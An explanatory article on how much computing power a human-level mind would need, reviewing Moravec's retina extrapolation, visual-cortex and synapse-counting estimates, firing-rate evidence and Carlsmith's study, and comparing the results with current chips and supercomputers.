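# How much computing power it would take to run a human-level mind

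## What is being measured, and in what units

Since the 1970s, computer scientists, roboticists and philosophers have tried to work out how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does. They usually give the answer in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions, multiplications and similar steps on decimal numbers that a machine carries out each second. Brains do not work by such steps, so every figure depends on an argument about what a computer would have to do to match a brain. Forecasters have used the figures to guess when hardware would be good enough for human-level artificial intelligence. Others have wanted to know whether a computer could ever run a copy of a particular person's brain.

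AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page from a research group that studies the future of AI, lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, a spread of sixteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). AI Impacts last updated the list in 2019, did not review the estimates in detail, and says that some look doubtful even at first sight. Without the doubtful ones, the estimates would still differ widely, because the people who made them were often answering different questions.

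### Three questions

One question is how much computing power it would take to emulate a particular brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a brain in detail and building from the scan a software model that behaves in essentially the way the original would. It distinguishes emulation from ordinary simulation, which reproduces only outward results. An emulation also reproduces the internal workings that cause those results, at some chosen level of description. For example, an emulator that runs an old console's games on a modern computer tracks the contents of the console's memory and what the processor does to them, but ignores the voltages in the transistors. The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much of the biology can be ignored in the same way, and neuroscientists do not agree on that. Because brains are noisy and very plausibly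 chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation stay within the range of behaviour the original might have shown under the same noise, not that it match the original thought for thought.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asks the less demanding question of how many FLOP/s are enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour of reading its description, and reviewing a *Nature* submission about as well as an average reviewer, within a week. Only the relation between inputs and outputs counts, so the program may work quite differently from a brain. Carlsmith leaves aside whether it is conscious or is the same person as a particular human.

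Another quantity is the minimum computing power on which any human-level program could run. Studying brains can give evidence that a certain amount is enough, but not that less would be too little. Carlsmith compares this to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists to study. If that bridge is brick, a builder can count the bricks and conclude that 100,000 are enough, but the count doesn't show whether a cleverer design would need a tenth as many. If the bridge is steel, asking how many bricks it is "equivalent" to makes little sense until someone specifies what the bricks are supposed to do. Carlsmith thinks the popular phrase "equivalent to the human brain" has the same problem.

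The three answers fall in a fixed order. A successful emulation could do everything the original brain could, so the computing power needed to run it is enough to match the brain's performance, and any amount that is enough must be at least the minimum. The gaps between the three are unknown and could be huge. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg and Bostrom's own figures for emulation run from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s, depending on how finely the software models the tissue. At the upper end of that range, almost any other way of doing the same mental work would take less computing power. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, gave a reason to expect a smaller gap between what the brain uses and the minimum. He argued that there are probably at least some tasks that occupy most of the brain's resources and that the brain performs about as efficiently as possible. If he is right,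 the minimum for the full range of human tasks cannot be far below what the brain itself uses. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. A very efficient program might also exist in principle but be impossible for anyone to find, so the minimum is a poor guide to what engineers will build.

### Neurons, synapses and firing rates

Most estimates start from the brain's signalling cells, the neurons. A typical neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends them along a single fibre, the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers often summarise the expected size of that push in one number, the synaptic weight, and changes in these weights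 are a large part of learning. Neurons also signal through direct electrical contacts and through chemicals that spread to many cells at once, and researchers disagree about how much these add to the computing power required.

The number of neurons is the best known of the quantities that follow. Authors commonly give it as 10^11, or 100 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, could not trace this round figure to any study. The modern count of 86 billion comes from a 2009 paper by Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group, which broke down brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei that carried a marker for neurons. Goriely points out that the group examined four brains, all male. He reconstructed the four results from the published average and range, found that they run from 78.8 to 95.4 billion, and calculated that with so small a sample the true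 average could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group later used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with an uncertainty range of 61 to 73 billion that does not overlap with the men's. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure and stressed how difficult post-mortem work on human brains is. The disagreement hardly matters for estimates of computing power, since 61 and 99 billion differ by a factor of 1.6 and 10^11 is close enough to either.

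It matters more that neurons differ greatly from one another. According to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Most of the brain's neurons are small granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the head. Each granule cell has only a handful of synapses, while another type of cerebellar cell can have 200,000.

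This is one reason why synapse counts are less certain. Synapses are also so small that they can only be seen with an electron microscope, and they decay soon after death. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) starts from the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex. It has around 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4×10^14 synapses. AI Impacts knew of no convincing measurements for the rest of the brain, so it extrapolated from the neocortex's share of the brain's volume (about 80%) and energy use (44%). The whole brain would have about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if the number is proportional to volume, and about 2.3 times as many if it is proportional to energy use, which gives a range of 1.8 to 3.2×10^14. Higher totals are sometimes the result of a mistake, as when AI Impacts found that Wikipedia had multiplied the cortical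 average of 7,000 by all 100 billion neurons in the brain to get 7×10^14. Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15, which allows for the textbook figure of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron.

Average firing rates are the least certain quantity, and the one older estimates got most wrong. A neuron can fire hundreds of times a second in a burst, and several well-known calculations of the brain's power assumed an average of about 100 spikes a second. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates 0.1 to 2. Recording bias explains part of the difference, because electrodes pick up active cells and perhaps 90% of neurons fire so rarely that experimenters miss them. The brain's limited energy supply is a stronger argument for a low average. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated how much energy the cortex uses, how much of it is available for spikes and how much each spike requires. AI Impacts reports that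 the result was an average of 0.16 spikes a second for a cortical neuron. Even with assumptions that all tend to understate the energy each spike requires, Lennie got only 0.94, and at 1.8 the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

AI Impacts extended Lennie's figure to the whole brain by assuming that energy use rises in proportion to volume and firing rate. This gives 0.29 spikes a second, though AI Impacts calls its own lines of reasoning relatively weak. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, but several of the experts he consulted used rates of up to 10. Assuming 100 spikes a second instead of 1 makes the final estimate a hundred times higher, even if there is no disagreement about how brains compute.

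### Operations, instructions and bits

A floating-point number is a set of digits multiplied by a power of some base, as in scientific notation, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a pair of such numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 9×10^19 FLOP in total. Estimates of brain power normally assume real time, meaning that one second of simulated or machine thought takes one second on the clock. A machine a thousandth as fast could still run the same program if it had enough memory, but a second of thought would take about 17 minutes.

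Earlier authors often used MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate 10^14 calculations per second, which is 100 million MIPS if each calculation is one instruction. MIPS can't be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because an instruction may add two numbers, fetch one from memory or jump to another part of the program, and on a modern chip a single instruction can start many floating-point operations at once.

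Other authors counted bits or "synaptic operations", and converting these to FLOP/s can change an estimate substantially. In 1996 Robert Freitas estimated that the brain processes 10^14 bits a second. He divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers handled 64-bit numbers, and got about 10^12 FLOP/s. If he had counted each bit as an operation, his estimate would have been 10^14. Carlsmith, who collected many such figures, did not investigate how their units compare with FLOP/s, so small differences between older estimates mean very little.

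Precision, the number of bits in each number, also complicates measures of hardware speed, because a chip can do far more operations a second on short numbers than on long ones. Scientific computing uses 64 bits, while much AI work uses 16, 8 or even 4. Brains seem to need few bits. One study that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse, another source gives 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage, and he guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough. If so, a machine's 64-bit speed greatly understates the computing power it could contribute to running a mind.

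### How fast present machines are

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a good gaming card of 2022, performs about 8×10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives total speeds for Lux, an American machine with just over 4,000 AMD Instinct MI355X chips, a current data-centre model. Dividing by 4,000 gives the speeds per chip in the table below. The chip is about 60 times as fast at 8-bit work as at 64-bit work.

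LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the largest supercomputer on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it reached 2.198×10^18 FLOP/s on the benchmark that decides the ranking, a large linear algebra problem solved with 64-bit numbers. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) also gives its score on a version that mixes high- and low-precision numbers, which is only 3.6 times higher because LineShine has no dedicated low-precision processors.

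AI companies now run larger installations that the ranking leaves out. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the two biggest AI data centres together have the equivalent of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 does roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Machine | Arithmetic | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
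| RTX 4090 gaming card | 32-bit | 8×10^13 |
| AMD MI355X data-centre chip | 64-bit | 8×10^13 |
| AMD MI355X data-centre chip | 8-bit | 5×10^15 |
| AMD MI355X data-centre chip | 4-bit | 10^16 |
| LineShine (measured) | 64-bit | 2.2×10^18 |
| LineShine (measured) | mixed | 7.9×10^18 |
| Two largest AI data centres together | 16-bit | 2×10^21 |

AI Impacts' range runs from about an eightieth of a gaming card's computing power to the combined power of some 4.5 billion LineShines.

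### Memory, bandwidth and training

To run the program, a fast enough computer also needs enough memory to hold the system's state and enough memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes per second that the processor can fetch from that memory. Suppose a model of the brain stores one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes in total. An MI355X has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fill about 350 of the chips, however fast they were. With 10^15 synapses, it would take up most of Lux. Storing all the synaptic weights in a large brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's wiring at every time step. Extra computation can sometimes make up for missing memory in this way, but the amount needed is usually large.

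Bandwidth is often the tighter limit. Carlsmith quotes a 2007 estimate by John Fiala that updating 10^14 synapses in software every hundredth of a second would involve 256,000 terabytes of traffic a second. LineShine runs far below its headline speed when data cannot arrive fast enough. On a benchmark that needs many more memory accesses for each calculation, TOP500 lists it at 2.2×10^16 FLOP/s, one hundredth of its headline speed, though it still ranks first. The problem is worse for larger machines because, as AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains, the connections needed to keep processors in quick contact grow faster than the number of processors. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, and he warns that his FLOP/s figures therefore don't show which actual computers would be sufficient.

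All of this concerns running compute, the rate of computation a finished system needs to operate. Training compute is the total computation used to produce the system, and it can be vastly larger. ResNet-152, which recognises what is in a picture, uses about 10^10 FLOP on each image but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself during training. A computer that could run a human-level mind in real time might therefore be far too slow to train one. Training consists largely of running the system repeatedly, so a system that needs more compute to run usually needs more to train.

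## Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

One way to estimate the FLOP/s needed to match the brain is to find a small part of the nervous system whose job a computer program can already do. Researchers work out how much computing the program needs, then multiply by how many times larger the whole brain is than that part. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Researchers can use it without knowing how neurons compute or which details of their biology matter. But the estimate is only right if the program does everything the tissue does, and if the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as that part does.

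### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec came to the question in the early 1970s, while programming a computer to judge depth from pairs of images. As Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared it with switching in computer circuits, and got about 10^12 operations a second. AI researchers then had machines that did about a million operations a second, so the estimate struck people as horribly pessimistic.

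In the mid-1980s he started again from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function is better understood than most of the brain's, and roboticists had written programs that did similar work. The best-known version of the calculation is in Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. The human retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each axon carries signals from one patch of the image, indicating differences in light across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). Moravec therefore treats the retina as making a million edge or motion detections per image, and he puts its speed at about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection in comparable video,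 which gives:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec takes to be 100,000 times that of the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 10^8 MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He says this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. The figure therefore estimates the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities, and it could be far too low for an emulation that tracks each cell.

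Merkle (1989) had made a similar estimate in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*. He assumed that a typical ganglion cell compares the light in the centre of its patch with the light around it 100 times a second, and that each comparison takes about 100 additions. A million ganglion cells would then perform 10^10 additions a second, ten times Moravec's figure. The textbook he used put the number of nerve cells in the brain between 10^10 and 10^12, or 100 to 10,000 times the number in the retina, so he estimated 10^12 to 10^14 additions a second for the whole brain. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, the ratio is 860, and Merkle's method gives about 9×10^12.

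The tenfold difference between the two retina figures comes entirely from the assumed number of images per second. Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate pictures, but Carlsmith notes that, by Moravec's own account, people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second.

### Two checks on the result

Moravec tested his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, puts its general-purpose part at only a thousand MIPS, but its special-purpose chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would. That is about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. Since the two players were nearly equal, Moravec concluded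 that the match supported his extrapolation from the retina.

The support is weak, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got the 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate he was testing. Kasparov's efficiency would have to be 30% if the brain's true figure were 10^13, and 0.03% if it were 10^16. Neither efficiency is obviously absurd for a brain that did not evolve to play chess.

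Such a comparison can be far off for other tasks. Moravec rates people's ability to do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second. An estimate based on arithmetic would be at least fourteen orders of magnitude below his estimate for the brain. Carlsmith's example is multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head, which takes a great many spikes but amounts to a single FLOP. He thinks recognising objects is a better test of what neurons can do, since animals have always needed to spot predators and food.

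Moravec also checked his estimate against memory. At one byte for each of its 10^14 synapses, the brain would hold 100 terabytes, or one megabyte for each of his estimated 100 million MIPS. Computers have had about the same ratio throughout their history. Moravec thinks this is because a machine with this ratio can run through its whole memory in about a second, which suits human users. But he also mentions audio and video processors with many MIPS per megabyte, and security cameras with many megabytes per MIPS. If useful machines can depart so far from the ratio, a brain could too, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

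### The 10^11 and 10^14 figures

Some later writers have misreported Moravec's result. Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, puts the brain at about 10^11 operations a second and cites Moravec's 1998 article, but the figure in that article is 100 million MIPS, a thousand times as much. Sotala suggests that if researchers emulated a brain in full biological detail and then found more efficient algorithms, an AI might suddenly be able to think 25 years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds. If the efficient version needed a thousand times more computing, this would take more than two hours.

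The figure appears again in Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), which lists estimates of the computing power required to run a mind. Sotala credits 10^11 FLOPS to Moravec's 1998 article and 10^14 FLOPS to a 1997 work by Nick Bostrom. According to a footnote, Sotala converted MIPS to FLOPS with a rough rule from Sandberg and Bostrom, in which FLOPS grow as MIPS to the power of 0.8. Sotala does not explain how the 10^11 was reached, and the 2010 paper has no note on conversion.

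*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998, first written in 1997) reports the 10^14 as the result of Moravec's retina calculation. Bostrom's own estimate, from counting signals between neurons, was 10^17, which he treated as an upper bound. Sotala's list therefore includes Moravec's calculation twice, once with a figure a thousand times too low and once under Bostrom's name.

### Volume, neurons or synapses

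In the mid-1980s, Moravec scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and estimated 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, which raised his estimate to 10^14. He explains that he made the change because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

The brain has about 10^11 neurons and the retina about 10^8, so scaling by neurons gives a factor of 1,000 and an estimate of 10^12 instructions a second for the whole brain. Reaching 10^13 requires a factor of 10,000, which is about right if the retina's light-sensitive cells are excluded, since Carlsmith puts its other neurons in the tens of millions. Scaling by synapses gives a much higher estimate. Carlsmith found a figure of about a billion synapses for the retina in the work of the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, though he wasn't sure where Sarpeshkar had got it. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the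 factor is 100,000 to a million, and the estimate rises to 10^14 to 10^15 instructions a second.

So estimates based on the same program and the same retina can differ by a factor of a thousand. On these figures, a retinal neuron has about ten synapses and the average neuron in the brain has at least a thousand, a difference that scaling by neuron count ignores.

Even the ratio of volumes is uncertain. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Sarpeshkar gives an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, for a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. By Sarpeshkar's figures, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, which reduces Moravec's estimate from 10^14 to 4×10^12.

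Anders Sandberg discussed this choice with Moravec in 1998, in an exchange that Carlsmith reports. Sandberg thought the two tissues were too different in structure to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec thought that neurons can be smaller without changing how much energy and material the tissue as a whole needs, and that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. This is a fair objection to counting cells, but it makes volume a good measure of computing only if a given volume of tissue always does about the same amount of computing, which is what the method was supposed to find out. Synapses would be the natural choice for anyone who thinks most of the brain's computing happens there, but the retina's synapse count is the least certain number in the calculation.

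### What the retina does besides finding edges

Moravec's program leaves out part of the retina's work. Carlsmith lists several other functions that neuroscientists have found there. The retina's ganglion cells compensate for the delay in processing a moving image, and they signal the missing flash when a regular series of flashes stops. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, and it helps to suppress vision while the eyes jump between points.

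Researchers can also train a neural network to predict the spikes of ganglion cells directly from the image, instead of programming such functions one by one. (A neural network here is a program made of many simple units, with connection strengths that training adjusts.) Carlsmith calculated how much computation two of these models need. Batty and colleagues built one in 2017 for primate cells, and it explained about 80% of the variation in their responses that any model could explain. It needs about 10^5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. If each of a million ganglion cells needed its own network, the whole retina would take about 10^14 FLOP/s.

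Maheswaranathan and colleagues published the other model in 2019. Its predictions for salamander cells had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, compared with about 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. The network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, nearly all of it in layers that many cells can share. Carlsmith supposed that one network could serve 2,500 cells, which works out to about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 for the retina. In a typical experiment, however, the network predicted the responses of only 5 to 15 cells. At that rate, the computation would be about 2×10^9 FLOP/s per cell and 2×10^15 for the retina, two hundred times as much. Carlsmith says he is unsure which number of cells to use.

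Scaling the three retina figures up to the whole brain gives the following ranges, in instructions per second for Moravec's program and FLOP/s for the networks.

| Basis for scaling | Factor | Moravec's program (10^9) | 2019 network (10^13) | 2017 network (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^18 | 4×10^17 to 10^19 |
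| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 | 4×10^17 |

The networks need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as Moravec estimated, and they still don't reproduce everything the retina does. They work on black-and-white images of at most 50 by 50 pixels, were trained on a narrow range of scenes, and don't adapt to changes in light. A complete model of the retina could therefore need even more computing.

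There are better reasons to think that the networks are wasteful. Carlsmith would be surprised if Moravec's figure for detecting edges and motion were right but the retina's other functions raised the total by a factor of 10,000 or more. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts he consulted, expected Moravec's robot-vision figures to be accurate. Carlsmith also compares the 2019 network with programs that recognise objects in photographs. One of these has to find edges in order to name the object in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. At ten images a second it needs about 10^10 FLOP/s, half of what the retina network uses on a much smaller patch. The builders of the retina networks wanted accurate predictions and had no particular reason to limit the computing, so the size of their models is weak evidence of how large a retina program needs to be.

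Some of the gap also arises because Moravec estimated the computing power needed to produce the retina's useful output, while the networks have to reproduce the timing of its spikes. The brain may not need all of that detail. Carlsmith treats the networks as weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s, and he wants to see experiments that try to make such models as small as possible.

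### Is the retina typical?

Bostrom argued that scaling up from the retina is unlikely to give too low an estimate. Brains are redundant, in that large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer doesn't need to copy each neuron. Bostrom's own estimate of 10^17 assumed no redundancy. Moravec's was a thousand times lower, and Bostrom took the difference as a sign of how much computation a good program might save. The saving would be smaller in the cortex if the cortex was less redundant than the retina, but he saw no reason to think it was. He expected evolution and individual learning to have optimised low-level tasks such as finding edges more thoroughly than higher thought. If anything, then, the cortex should have more redundancy for a program to remove.

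Moravec made a similar point in his reply to Sandberg, suggesting that the importance of vision might have made the retina denser in computation than average neural tissue. Sandberg had instead thought that the retina could be a misleading sample of the brain because it is highly optimised and has a stereotyped layout.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Bostrom's argument is about how many neurons the brain uses for a given piece of work, and on that point it seems reasonable. But it doesn't show that the cortex's work is as simple to program as the retina's. The retina passes signals mostly in one direction, while the cortex has more connections and a lot of feedback. The retina also learns less than the rest of the brain, and a program that detects edges with fixed rules includes no computing for learning. E.J. Chichilnisky, a retina specialist whom Carlsmith interviewed,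 thought the difference in learning was probably one of degree. Markus Meister, another specialist, didn't think the retina was particularly simple. He said it probably has a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. Several retina experts were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it.

Bostrom saw a practical problem with Moravec's figure. To run a mind with only that much computing power, programmers would have to replace groups of a thousand cortical neurons with something that needed much less computation, and in the 1990s nobody knew enough about the cortex to do that. He thought they might have to build a complete artificial brain first to learn how. In that case, the first human-level machine would need more computing power than Moravec estimated from the retina, even if that much would be enough to run a mind.

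### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Because the retina may be unlike the cortex, an estimate can start from the visual cortex instead. Image-recognition networks do part of what the visual cortex does. Units in their early layers respond to lines and edges at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a network trained to classify images to predict the firing of neurons in monkey V1. It accounted for 51.6% of the explainable variation, slightly more than a network they had trained directly on the neurons' responses. Yamins and colleagues (2014) found a similar match, about 50%, in an area that handles a later stage of vision.

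Carlsmith bases his estimate on EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network designed to use little computing power. On a standard test with 1,000 categories, its top five guesses include the right label about 95% of the time, similar to the score of a human who took the test. It needs 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate.

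To turn this into a figure for the brain, Carlsmith also has to guess what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into this sort of recognition, and how much bigger the network would have to be to match people fully. It would have to be bigger because such programs do much worse on unfamiliar sets of photographs, and because people can tell apart far more than 1,000 kinds of thing. He allows a factor of 10 for the finer resolution of human vision, or 100 for a network that copes better with new images. He uses 1,000 for the high end, which he says he more or less made up.

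In his middle case, the task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity and the network has to be 100 times larger, so it needs 10^12 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

| Case | Share of the brain's capacity used | Increase in network size | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
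|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 |

The share of the visual cortex's activity that goes into naming objects is the harder number to defend, because this region also does much else. The firing of V1 neurons in mice varies with the animal's own movements and with where it thinks it is in a virtual maze. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in monkey V1, and the picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them.

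Asking what share of the visual cortex's work the networks do may not make sense. Carlsmith compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The similarities between the networks and the cortex don't settle the matter, because a good prediction can have an uninteresting explanation. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that a single obvious fact about a computer can account for half the variation in the activity of its transistors.

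Estimates from other senses and skills also depend on a guess about how much of the brain does the task. Carlsmith cites three that he did not check. Eric Drexler took a speech-recognition program that needs 10^9 FLOP/s, assumed that the same task occupies at least 0.1% of the brain, and got 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. For machine translation he used 10^11 FLOP/s and 1%, and got 10^13. Ray Kurzweil took a program that locates sounds using 10^11 calculations a second, assumed 0.1%, and got 10^14. Kurzweil's program needs as much computing power as Drexler's translator, so the tenfold difference between their results comes entirely from the share of the brain that each assumed.

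Carlsmith gives all these estimates less weight than those from counting signals between neurons, which he puts at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks the visual cortex offers weak evidence that this range isn't much too low, because to get well above 10^17 he would have to suppose that the image classifier uses only about a thousandth of the computing needed to match 1% of V1. But the result depends heavily on which program he starts from. EfficientDet-D7, a network that also finds where each object is in the picture, needs about 300 times as much computing per image as EfficientNet-B2. If Carlsmith had used it and kept his other high-end assumptions, he would have got 10^19 to 10^20.

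## Counting signals between neurons

Most published estimates don't rely on a program that already does part of the brain's work. Their authors count the signals that pass between neurons and decide how much arithmetic each signal is worth:

neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × operations per synaptic event = operations per second

A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse. The first three factors give the number of these events per second in the whole brain, and researchers can in principle measure all three. The fourth depends on which parts of a synapse's behaviour a computer would need to reproduce.

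In 1997 Bostrom used 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 spikes a second, and 5 bits of information per signal, and he counted each bit as an operation:

10^11 × 5×10^3 × 100 × 5 = 2.5×10^17

He gave the result as 10^17, and thought that the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower. Ray Kurzweil's version of 1999, which Carlsmith quotes, has 1,000 connections per neuron, each performing 200 calculations a second:

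10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2×10^16

Both rates are far above the 0.1 to 1 spikes a second that the brain's energy supply seems to allow. At those lower rates, Bostrom's result falls by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to between 2.5×10^14 and 2.5×10^15. It falls by another factor of five if a computer can handle each 5-bit signal in a single operation.

The table makes the same change to three other estimates that Carlsmith collected.

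| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes a second | Operations per event | Result | Result at 0.1 to 1 spikes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5×10^17 | 2.5×10^14 to 2.5×10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2×10^16 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Rahul Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4×10^14 | 5 | about 50 | 6×10^16 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
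| Max Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Carlsmith found that estimates based on counting signals between neurons range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, mainly because their authors assumed different synapse counts and firing rates. Most of them made the same assumption about how to count, so the rough agreement between their estimates is weak evidence that the estimates are right. If reproducing a synaptic event takes a thousand operations, nearly all of these estimates are too low.

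### Carlsmith's study

Carlsmith made a much more careful count for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do the things people do. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was estimating how much computation it would take to train such systems and needed a figure for the brain. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and compared four methods. The one he trusts most, which he calls the mechanistic method, is a version of the formula above. The other three scale up from one part of the brain, use physical limits on what the brain can do with its energy, or start from how much its parts communicate.

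He concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at any cognitive task, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgments. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

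The mechanistic method relies on the argument that what happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that responds to the same incoming signals with the same outgoing ones could therefore replace the cell, even if it ignored nearly all of the cell's chemistry. Carlsmith adds up the computing power needed to pass signals across synapses, decide when each neuron fires, and learn. He then asks whether the brain's other kinds of signal would add much.

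### The cost of a synaptic event

With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the brain has 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events every second.

Carlsmith's low estimate is one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse, because in the simplest model a computer only has to add the synaptic weight to the next neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks use two operations per connection, because they multiply each input by a weight before adding it. But those inputs resemble firing rates, and a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a firing rate, so by this comparison each spike probably takes fewer than two operations.

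In a real synapse, a spike doesn't always cause a release of transmitter, and the chance that it will ranges from below 0.1 at some release sites to above 0.9 at others. The channels in the receiving membrane also take time to open and close, so the effect on voltage builds up and fades gradually. Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this time course alone, but two of Carlsmith's experts thought that a model could summarise it easily or leave it out. Imitating random release should also take little computation, since a computer can easily draw numbers from a simple distribution. However, the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in some more complicated way. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP per event, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for error. That gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

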